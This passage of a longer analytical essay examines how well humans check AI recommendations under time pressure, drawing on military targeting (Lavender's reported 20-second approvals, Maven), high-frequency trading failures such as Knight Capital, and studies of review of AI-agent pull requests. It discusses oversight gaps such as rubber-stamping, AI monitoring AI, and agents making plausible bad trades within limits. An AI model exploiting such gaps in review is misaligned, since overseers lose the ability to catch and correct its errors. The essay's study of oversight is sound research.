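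Checking fixed targets in advance needn't take an enormous staff. If analysts re-examined 13,000 sites once a year and spent four hours on each, the work would take 52,000 hours, or about 29 people working 1,800 hours a year. At eight hours per site, it would take about 58 people. The real lists cover more countries, and some sites need several specialists, so the true number would be higher. Even so, the workload is far more manageable than one might expect from the 86 seconds per target in the earlier table.

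The evidence suggests that people had years to check the site and that at least one of them did so successfully. The finding then did not reach the database, and in the final weeks commanders' hurry made another check less likely. It is still unclear whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

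### Twenty seconds per target: Israel's Lavender system

Minab is an unusual test of human checking because people made the original error. The best-known allegation that officers approved an AI's judgements with little checking concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

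One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the article said officers used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Responsible Statecraft, citing the magazine, describes this check as "a few seconds of rubber-stamping". According to the testimony, intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names, found about 90% correct, and then received permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

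If 90% accuracy held across the whole list of 37,000 people, 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake. Checking that a target was male could reveal only a few of those errors. The sample tested the system's average accuracy, but it couldn't show which names were wrong.

The officer also spoke of approving dozens of targets a day. Even 60 approvals at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. The officer may have had other duties, but the number of targets alone doesn't explain the speed. In many cases, an urgent deadline doesn't explain it either, because the officers said the army often struck these people at home at night. The more likely explanations are that the army wanted more targets and no longer required a real examination.

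The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The denial conflicts with the testimony about what the system did, but the rule may have existed even if officers didn't follow it. Testimony from six anonymous officers can't show how common the practice was across the army, and the reported 20 seconds may have been one person's step in a process where others had also looked at the target.

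### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

Judging whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall takes evidence from more than one bad strike. In *Maven's dawn*, published by Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looks for that evidence in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's AI in December 2017. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased afterwards, with no evidence that AI reduced it.

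This is useful evidence against the claim that better detection automatically protects civilians, but much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so researchers can compare outcomes before and after its arrival, but not between strikes with and without it. At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the air campaign intensified. Outside investigators also struggle to confirm deaths in areas that the militant group al-Shabaab controls.

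AI can also increase the total number of mistakes while lowering the error rate, because it makes more strikes possible. If a military hits 100 targets and 2% are mistakes, it makes two mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but makes it possible to hit 1,000 targets, the military makes ten. Supporters who said targeting had become twice as accurate and critics who said the system was killing more civilians would both be right. To separate AI's effect on accuracy from its effect on the number of strikes in Somalia, researchers would need a record of which targets it had nominated and an estimate of how many strikes would have happened without it.

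Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

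The commander at Barisha had far less time than the planners of the Minab strike, because an approaching vehicle could have threatened the raid within minutes. The AI detected the vehicle correctly and faster than people had, but this did not shorten the time needed to learn who was inside.

The US military has acknowledged one civilian death in a separate set of strikes in Iraq in 2024, for which it used Maven to help identify targets. Airwars named the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

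### The military case for speed

Commanders have their best argument for speed when a target is moving. Suppose a missile launcher can fire again in 20 minutes and a thorough check takes 30. If commanders insist on the check, the launcher could fire and kill people before it is finished. Albergotti reports that the US military currently uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, where faster detection can help most. If the software finds the launcher ten minutes sooner, people can have time to finish the check.

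Speed can also stop an enemy from recovering. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." According to Klare, American officials made much the same point about Iran, saying that striking quickly and continuously prevents its forces from rebuilding. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people.

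According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, thinks a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful against an equal such as China, because the pace and scale would be so different. Hegseth made the competitive argument at a Senate hearing, saying "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

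This is step 4 of the argument from haste, applied to war. It is plausible where two forces are racing to hit each other's launchers or aircraft. But it assumes that each extra strike is useful, and a strike on a wrong target uses up a missile without weakening the enemy. The results in Iran are also mixed. O'Connor reports that, nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Hitting 13,000 targets quickly was not enough to stop the attacks or end the blockade, though a slower campaign might have gone worse.

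AI could reduce targeting mistakes as well as increase them. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school by searching Iranian business listings. This is a reasonable argument for using AI to check targets, but it is much weaker support for using AI to produce more targets.

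Supporters and critics disagree about how much protection human approval gives. Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking a target from AI that controls it. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to CNN. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the distinction is superficial if people rubber-stamp the system's recommendations. The distinction still matters legally because a commander remains responsible. But that responsibility protects civilians only if it makes the commander check the AI's advice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias is strongest in the situations where speed is most valuable.

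### Changing how people review targets

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Existing law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions, but CNN reports that it sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

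The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, so that it also covers mission planning. The defence analyst Bryan Clark calls this a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the steps that members of Congress are taking but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

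A rule that only required human approval would have made no difference at Minab, because people had approved the strike. A more useful rule would specify the evidence needed for approval. For a fixed target, it could require vetting and a recent image. A lawyer could then refuse to clear a site because its image was seven years old, without having to prove that the site had changed.

Some targeting specialists want AI to do part of this work. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare the target database automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. If 1% of 13,000 entries were wrong, and the software flagged 80% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones, it would send about 750 entries for human review, of which 104 would be wrong. At four hours per entry, twenty analysts could review them in just under four weeks, compared with more than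 a year for the whole list. But the software would miss the other 26 wrong entries, and people might trust those more because they had not been flagged.

The comparison has to use information from outside the target database, because an AI that reads only the old entry will repeat its mistake, however carefully it reasons. Public maps can also be wrong, because an enemy could label a missile base as a school. When the sources conflict, the software should therefore send the case to an analyst rather than automatically remove the site from the list.

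Warnings also need consequences. If CNN's sources are right, commanders at the start of the Iran war already had alerts about old intelligence and went ahead anyway, so more alerts would probably not have stopped them. The software could instead block a fixed target with an expired record until an analyst had examined it. Commanders could still override the block in an emergency if they gave a reason and someone outside the operation reviewed it afterwards. The reason would have to be urgent, such as a launcher about to fire, and not just a wish for a longer target list.

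So far, the Pentagon's largest visible commitment is to faster targeting. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent, separately budgeted programme. CSIS reports a request of $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system in the 2027 budget. If an analyst costs $200,000 a year, the 58 people in the more cautious estimate above would cost $11.6 million a year, about 0.5% of that request. Since the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder presents as a move towards the automated checks that specialists want.

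Exercises could show whether a new review process works. The US Army already uses them to measure how quickly a small team can process targets. The organisers could add sites that had become schools or clinics since their database entries were written, then count how many the team approved at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 targets a day. If the team approved as many of these sites at the slowest pace as at the fastest, more time wouldn't solve the problem.

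## Financial markets faster than human review

At the fastest pace of the Iran campaign, a single officer approving every strike would have had 86 seconds for each. On a stock exchange, computers finish competing for a trade within millionths of a second, and nobody reviews individual trades. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades in the early 2000s. Markets are now almost entirely electronic, which makes them the longest record of competition pushing people out of individual decisions. Most of the software in this record places orders itself instead of advising people, and much of it isn't AI in the modern sense, so the record is better evidence about speed, rivalry and safeguards than about how people treat advice.

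### Why a few microseconds are worth money

Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for $10.00 on one exchange, and the price on another exchange jumps to $10.02. Until the firm withdraws its offer, anyone can buy at $10.00 and resell at a profit. The firm's computer sends a cancellation while its rivals' computers send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so whoever is first wins. Traders call this contest latency arbitrage.

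Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the market. Even if every firm sees the new price at the same instant and owns identical equipment, one message has to be processed first, and its sender makes money. Firms therefore always have a reason to become slightly faster than their rivals, however fast they already are. The paper estimates that just one kind of trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

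Ordinary market data record the winners of these races but not the losers. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed orders. The data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, contained 2.2 billion messages. Each FTSE 100 share had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and the average race was worth about £2.

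A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 25,000 times the typical winning margin. Cost is another reason nobody checks these trades. A reviewer paid £30 an hour costs £2 every four minutes, so a firm wouldn't pay for individual review even if the exchange allowed time for it.

The record also gives unusually direct evidence for step 4 of the argument from haste, that slower competitors lose ground. Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms won 82% of the races and, on balance, profited from everyone else's outdated offers. The data can't show whether any of the losers were slow because a person was checking, but most of them probably just had slower equipment.

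The race costs investors as a whole about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending it would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Electronic trading has still made markets cheaper to use overall. Even under their broadest definition of a race, more than half of trading volume took place outside races. A pension fund, for example, can spend weeks deciding whether to own a share and leave only the buying to a computer.

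### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a large investor's software began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The software was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant many buyers. But much of the volume that afternoon came from fast traders passing contracts among themselves, so the software sold faster as real buyers disappeared.

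In October 2010, Gregg Berman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told an industry conference that standing orders to buy the E-Mini had covered about 100,000 contracts on the morning of May 6 (Berman 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). That had fallen to 15,000 contracts by 2.40 pm and to 1,000 about four minutes later. The price fell 5% in five minutes. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and the price then recovered over about ten minutes.

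Individual shares crashed while the E-Mini was recovering. Hundreds of shares and funds briefly traded at absurd prices, some at a penny or less. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then gained more than 25% in five minutes.

SEC staff interviewed the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. These firms had stopped trading on 6 May because prices were moving too fast and they couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a data error. Some had also hit their own risk limits. Each firm was prudent to stop, as a careful checker should decline to act on information it can't verify. But a market needs buyers, and when many firms pulled out at once, they made the crash worse. The crash is a counterexample to the usual assumption among advocates of human checking that refusing to act is the safe choice.

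Checking what had happened took much longer than the crash itself. The SEC needed about three months to assemble the records of share orders into one database, and people who knew the data warned the agency's staff that nobody could reconstruct trading down to the millisecond.

### Knight Capital: 97 emails and 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

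In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The feature split large customer orders into small ones, and a counter stopped it once it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter and didn't retest the old code. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. No second technician checked the installation.

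| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8.01 a.m. | Knight's system starts emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9.30 | It has sent 97 such emails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9.30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| Soon after | Senior staff see huge positions building up in one account |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new software from the seven working servers, which then develop the same fault |
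| About 10.15 | The orders stop |

Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in the shares of 154 companies. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of other shares. It lost about $10 million a minute on average.

Staff had almost an hour and a half to act on the emails but didn't, because Knight had never designed these messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. As with the school at Minab, the warning existed, but nobody responsible would have looked where it was.

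After the market opened, staff knew something was wrong but not what. The account where the positions appeared had a limit of $2 million, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that. The screen didn't display the limit, raise an alarm or block further orders, and it lagged on busy days. Because several systems used the same account, staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

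Knight took too long to find the fault, but staff could have disconnected the system without finding it first. Disconnecting would have disrupted customers who relied on the system, which normally carried at least 1% of all American share trading, and staff had no written guidance on when to accept that disruption. If the loss built up steadily, a rule to disconnect within five minutes and investigate afterwards would have limited it to around $50 million.

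### What replaced review of each trade

Regulators responded to fast trading by making firms decide in advance what their computers may not do. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed a customer's or the firm's preset credit or capital limit, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates.

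These checks work at any speed because they need little judgement. If a customer asked to buy 1,000 shares and the broker has already bought 1,000, the next order is a mistake, regardless of why the software sent it. The comparison relies on the customer's instruction instead of the software's output. One part of Knight's system detected that the orders had been filled, but it was not connected to the part that kept sending them. Many firms and exchanges add a kill switch, which cancels a trader's outstanding orders and blocks new ones.

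People still have to choose and test the limits. They have plenty of time to do this, but Knight's case shows that they may not do it well. The rule had applied for more than a year when the fault occurred, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied it. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the order system itself went wrong.

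The rule also requires a chief executive to certify the controls each year. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and didn't notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. Checking the controls instead of each trade gave people months rather than microseconds, but they still signed without careful review.

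An earlier, smaller accident had given Knight a reason to review its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading, much as NORAD had displayed a simulated attack in 1979, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not review its controls more widely. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, far less than it had lost in the larger accident. That loss was a much stronger incentive to install good controls, but it came too late to help Knight, which merged with a competitor the year after the accident.

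### Whether trading halts work

A trading halt gives everyone more time at once. The best evidence for halts is the five-second pause in the flash crash. The large investor sold about half of its contracts after 2.45 p.m., while the price was rising, so the recovery didn't depend on the selling ending. In their joint report, excerpted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators credit the pause with giving traders time to reassess and software time to reset. One crash isn't enough to show that the price wouldn't have recovered without the pause. Five seconds is also very little time for a person to verify anything, so much of the benefit probably came from interrupting the software.

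The market-wide halts didn't take effect that day because prices hadn't fallen far enough. Regulators therefore added halts for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all American exchanges stopped trading it for another five. This replaced the uncoordinated pauses of individual firms with a common one. Berman called the trial a success after about a dozen halts, but he also wanted limits that would forbid trades outside a range of prices. Such limits prevent trades at absurd prices while letting trading continue at sensible ones.

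A harder test came on 24 August 2015. Before the stock market opened, E-Mini futures fell by 5%, the most the rules allowed, and the exchange paused them from 9.25 to 9.30. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC report, records that the main fund tracking the S&P 500 then opened 5.2% down. The pause had done little to calm traders. Exchanges halted individual shares and funds more than a thousand times that day. Halting shares individually makes funds harder to price, because traders can't see current prices for all the shares a fund owns.

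Halts can also bring forward the selling they are meant to contain. Suppose an investor plans to sell over the next hour, prices are down 4%, and trading will stop if the fall reaches 5%. The investor might be unable to sell later, so they sell immediately and push the price closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The prospect of a trading halt seems to have rushed traders in China in January 2016. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rules that evening. Bad economic news was also driving prices down, so the case doesn't show how much of the fall the rules caused. The small gap between the limits probably made the fall worse, since anyone who saw the first halt knew that the market might soon close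 for the day and had a reason to sell quickly. Designers of trading halts have to weigh this pressure to act before a halt against the time the halt then gives people to think.

### Taking away the reward for speed

Trading halts interrupt the speed race in an emergency. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose ending it on ordinary days too, by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them at a single price. Firms that saw the same news would compete on price instead of speed.

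A small speed advantage would then rarely help. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rival would benefit only if news arrived during the 10 microseconds when it could still respond and its rival couldn't. A tenth of a second is 100,000 microseconds, so this would happen with about one piece of news in 10,000. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013), a submission to the US futures regulator, also predicts that batching would attract more standing orders and make small flash crashes less likely. This prediction comes from a model, not from a working exchange.

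A speed bump is a more modest change, in which the exchange delays certain orders very briefly. If the exchange delayed every message equally, the same firm would still arrive first. To protect a firm with an outdated offer, the exchange has to delay the order to buy while letting the firm cancel or reprice its offer without delay.

Batch auctions and speed bumps are common rules too, but neither restores human review. Even a tenth of a second is too short for a person to look at an order. An exchange could hold an auction every ten minutes, but investors would have to wait for each trade while new information arrived, and most would see little benefit in having a person inspect a £2 decision. Ending a race allows human review only if someone chooses to use the extra time for it. Exchanges also have a reason to keep the current system, because they sell fast data and space for traders' computers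 close to their own.

### AI agents and shared advice

Financial regulators now expect AI to make more of these decisions. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents. Many of the uses are outside trading, such as the fraud detection and customer service mentioned in Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

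At a central banking conference in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She also said that firms may need more sophisticated ways of holding someone accountable.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had reached a similar position earlier that month. Its consultation document, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposes 12 practices and has no legal force. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the limits of human review at scale shaped the board's advice on oversight. Having AI monitor AI solves the problem of speed but does not solve the problem of correlated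 errors.

Existing checks on orders would still catch some failures. A capital limit stops a runaway AI agent as well as a runaway Power Peg, because it doesn't depend on why the software sent the orders. It is much less useful against an agent that makes plausible trades for a bad reason and stays within every limit.

Shared advice is a harder problem, which more review time at each firm wouldn't solve. Suppose that 40 funds use similar AI models, and that after a bad morning each model recommends selling £50 million of the same bond. Buyers are willing to take £500 million at close to the current price. The market can absorb the £200 million that four funds would sell, but if all 40 sell, £2 billion of bonds goes on sale and the price collapses. A reviewer at any one fund could spend an hour on the recommendation and correctly find nothing wrong with it, because the danger comes from the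 other 39 funds selling at the same time.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) raised the concern that firms relying on similar models could take the same positions and react in the same way under stress. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank was using simulations to test whether AI agents would herd and so amplify a sell-off. In March 2026, its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets, and said it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly" (Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026)). The worry is well founded but so far mostly unconfirmed. Ordinary trading software and human investors also herd, so the Bank's tests would have to show that AI makes herding worse.

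Only someone who can see many firms at once can check for this kind of danger. A regulator could ask firms which models they use and test them all on the same simulated market shock, in advance and without time pressure. During a real shock, an exchange could halt trading, though the funds might still want to sell when it reopened.

### How far the comparison reaches

Markets have managed without human review of each trade partly because trades are unusually easy to control. A computer can measure a trade's price and size at once, and the firm can see within seconds or days whether it made money. Exchanges can sometimes undo the worst mistakes. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from a reference price, although traders complained that the process was opaque. Sales at a 50% discount stood. Knight also had to bear the loss on its positions. Orders also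 pass through an exchange or a broker, which can refuse them or halt trading for everyone at once.

Some AI advice outside finance has enough of these features for similar controls to work. A hospital can set a maximum dose that no software may exceed, and an insurer can cap the claims an AI approves in a day. Such limits suit large numbers of similar decisions, where people can agree beforehand on what counts as an obvious mistake.

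Mistakes in advice about whether to buy a company, impose sanctions or move troops towards a border are harder to detect and reverse than mistakes in trading. There is no immediate measure of whether the advice is wrong, and its effects may take years to appear. Once a neighbour has responded to a mobilisation, a government can't have it cancelled like a trade on an exchange. In many cases this matters less because, as Drexler points out, strategic decisions are usually less urgent.

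The difficult cases are those where people must decide as quickly as traders but without the safeguards that markets have. The captain of the *Vincennes* couldn't recall his missiles, and no limit on price or quantity could have helped him determine whether the aircraft was hostile. In a nuclear crisis, no one has the power to halt both sides for five minutes.

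## Software and office work: how much AI output gets checked

Software teams can usually make everyone wait while a change is checked, which nobody can do in a nuclear crisis. Programmers propose a change to shared code as a pull request, a set of edits that takes effect only when someone with the right permissions merges it into the project. Before that, a reviewer can read the edited lines, run the program, ask questions and insist on corrections. A pull request can wait for a day or a month, and the team can often undo a bad change after merging it. The decision window is therefore seldom short. If reviewers have too little time, the usual cause is the number of changes or a wish to release software sooner.

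AI agents now write entire pull requests. GitHub, which hosts a great deal of open-source software, keeps a public record of each one and of everyone who commented on it, so researchers can count how often people look at the agents' work. They can't easily tell how carefully people look, because a reviewer who has tested every line and one who has read nothing can leave the same short approval. Reading the agent's summary or seeing that its own tests passed doesn't count as verification.

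### Who reviews the agents' work

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found a recorded review for 12,975 (39%). Of the reviewed pull requests, 7,625 (59%) were reviewed only by AI agents and 4,034 (31%) by both people and agents. The paper's text mistakenly gives the latter share as 40.34%.

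Some of these projects also had human-written pull requests in the sample, which allows a fairer comparison:

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

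In the shared projects, people were about as likely to review an agent's work as a person's. The low overall figure comes from the other projects, where people reviewed only about 10% of agent-written pull requests. The sample has no human-written pull requests from those projects, so it is unclear whether their members neglect AI output in particular or rarely review anything.

In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding these and other automated commands, people made 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. The remaining comments include both detailed criticism and remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Someone who instructs an agent may also have read the pull request carefully first.

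Duma and colleagues counted changes without comments as unreviewed, although a project's maintainers may read a change and merge it without commenting. They also included changes that were never merged. An unread pull request that nobody merges wastes the submitter's effort but adds no unchecked code to the project.

### Unreviewed merges became less common

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, counted only merged changes and followed them over time. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for human-written changes. The two studies' headline figures may conflict less than they appear to, because Duma and colleagues' dataset seems to date mostly from around mid-2025.

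The fall is evidence against the idea that people check steadily less as agents spread. But projects still merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, with less discussion per changed line. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

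Agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues regard both definitions as defensible. For the narrower question of whether a person checks AI output, the developer should count, because reading an agent's code is different from rereading one's own. But the developer also asked for the change and probably wants it merged.

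Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could occur together. Suppose a project gets 100 agent-written changes a week, and people at first review 50 of them for ten minutes each. The project then requires review for most changes, and people review 86 for five minutes each. The share without review falls from 50% to 14%, but total review time also falls, from 500 minutes to 430.

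### Faster merging is weak evidence of careless merging

A short review may just mean that the change was easy to check. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that developers used agents most for documentation, tests and updates to the outside software a project relies on. For a closer comparison, the researchers drew 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people from the same Python projects and periods.

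The agents' changes still went through faster, but the difference was negligible. A randomly chosen agent pull request merged sooner than a randomly chosen human one about 57% of the time. Both groups had a median of one comment per pull request, but the agents' average was higher, at 2.24 against 1.54, apparently because a few of their pull requests set off long discussions. Pull requests by OpenAI's Codex merged faster than people's and drew fewer comments, while those by Cognition's Devin drew considerably more.

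Projects also merged agent-written pull requests less often than human-written ones (77% of 9,428, compared with about 85%). Some of the unmerged requests may have lapsed because nobody pursued them, but approval was clearly not automatic. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs, and found that merged agent-written changes were the source slightly less often than human-written ones. This method misses bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

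In one example from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, a reviewer early in a project's use of Devin sent a change back several times and told the agent, "Don't edit this file at all." Much later, the same reviewer approved another of Devin's changes with minimal discussion after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that people and agents had adapted to each other. The reviewer may have learned when Devin was reliable or may have stopped looking closely, and the record is not enough to tell which.

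### Company data and longer queues

The most worrying figures come from companies. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of data from the coding and project-tracking systems of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review, human or AI, and the median time in review was 441.5% longer.

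Faros has a commercial interest in these results because its product, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, helps organisations "observe, optimize, and govern AI coding at scale". In the essay *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026), a programmer who maintains open-source projects, warns readers about this conflict but takes the figures seriously because they are large and agree with other sources.

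The 31.3% increase is hard to interpret because Faros gives no starting level, and the figure could refer to either the share or the number of changes merged without review. If 10% of merged changes originally had no review, a 31.3% rise in the share would bring it to 13.1%. A 31.3% rise in the number would bring the share to only about 11.3%, assuming the same number of developers, because each developer was also merging 16.2% more pull requests.

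Longer time in review doesn't mean that reviewers are reading more carefully. The clock keeps running while a change waits for attention, and even a small increase in work can lengthen a queue enormously. In a standard model where pull requests arrive at random,

$$\text{average time in review} = \frac{\text{time to check one pull request}}{1 - \text{share of the reviewer's time in use}}$$

If a check takes 30 minutes and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a pull request spends an average of 150 minutes in review. If 20% more pull requests arrive, the reviewer is busy 96% of the time and the average rises to 750 minutes, although each check still takes 30 minutes. Faros found that pull requests had also become 51% larger, which would add to reviewers' work even if the number of pull requests stayed the same.

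Agents' code may also take longer to check because the tools often discard the agent's reasoning. A human author can usually explain why they made a change, but the reviewer of an agent's change may have to work that out from the code. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing an agent's work.

Faros also reports that incidents, such as outages, per merged pull request rose by 243%, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 58% and merges per developer by 16%, which would imply a rise of about 36% per pull request if the number of developers stayed the same. The three figures may cover different sets of teams. Faros has not yet adjusted for the larger size of the changes, so the data don't show that missing reviews caused the incidents.

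### Why company and open-source figures differ

Agarwal and colleagues looked for human review of agents' changes, whereas Faros looked for any kind of review on all changes. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros' data. People opened most of the rest, often with AI help, and could check the AI's code before submitting it.

That earlier check may be weakening too. Developers in the latest Faros dataset accepted 60% of AI-generated code, compared with 20% in the previous one, although the comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different companies. Faros attributes much of the rise to tools that apply edits directly instead of suggesting them. Developers who no longer approve each edit may not read the code properly until they review the finished change, if at all.

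Companies and open-source projects also have different reasons to merge. An employee may have to merge a colleague's pull request by Friday because a customer is waiting for it, whereas a volunteer maintainer can ignore a stranger's pull request indefinitely.

Large projects can dominate a total as well. For example, nine projects might each merge ten agent-written changes, one of them unreviewed, while a tenth merges 910, of which 637 are unreviewed. The pooled rate of unreviewed changes would be about 65%, but the median project's rate would be only 10%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore plotted both rates. The pooled rate better measures how much unchecked code exists, while the median better describes how most projects behave.

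### What reviewers say they do when time runs out

None of these records isolates the effect of a deadline. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked about one directly in a survey of 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents imagined that part of a change was probably fine, but that they couldn't verify it in time. They said what they would usually do if the author was a person, and if it was an AI:

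| Usual response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

These answers suggest that lack of time would make reviewers refuse AI-written code, contrary to step 5 of the argument from haste. Refusing does little harm here because the old code usually keeps running, whereas an air-defence officer who refuses to decide may be hit by a missile.

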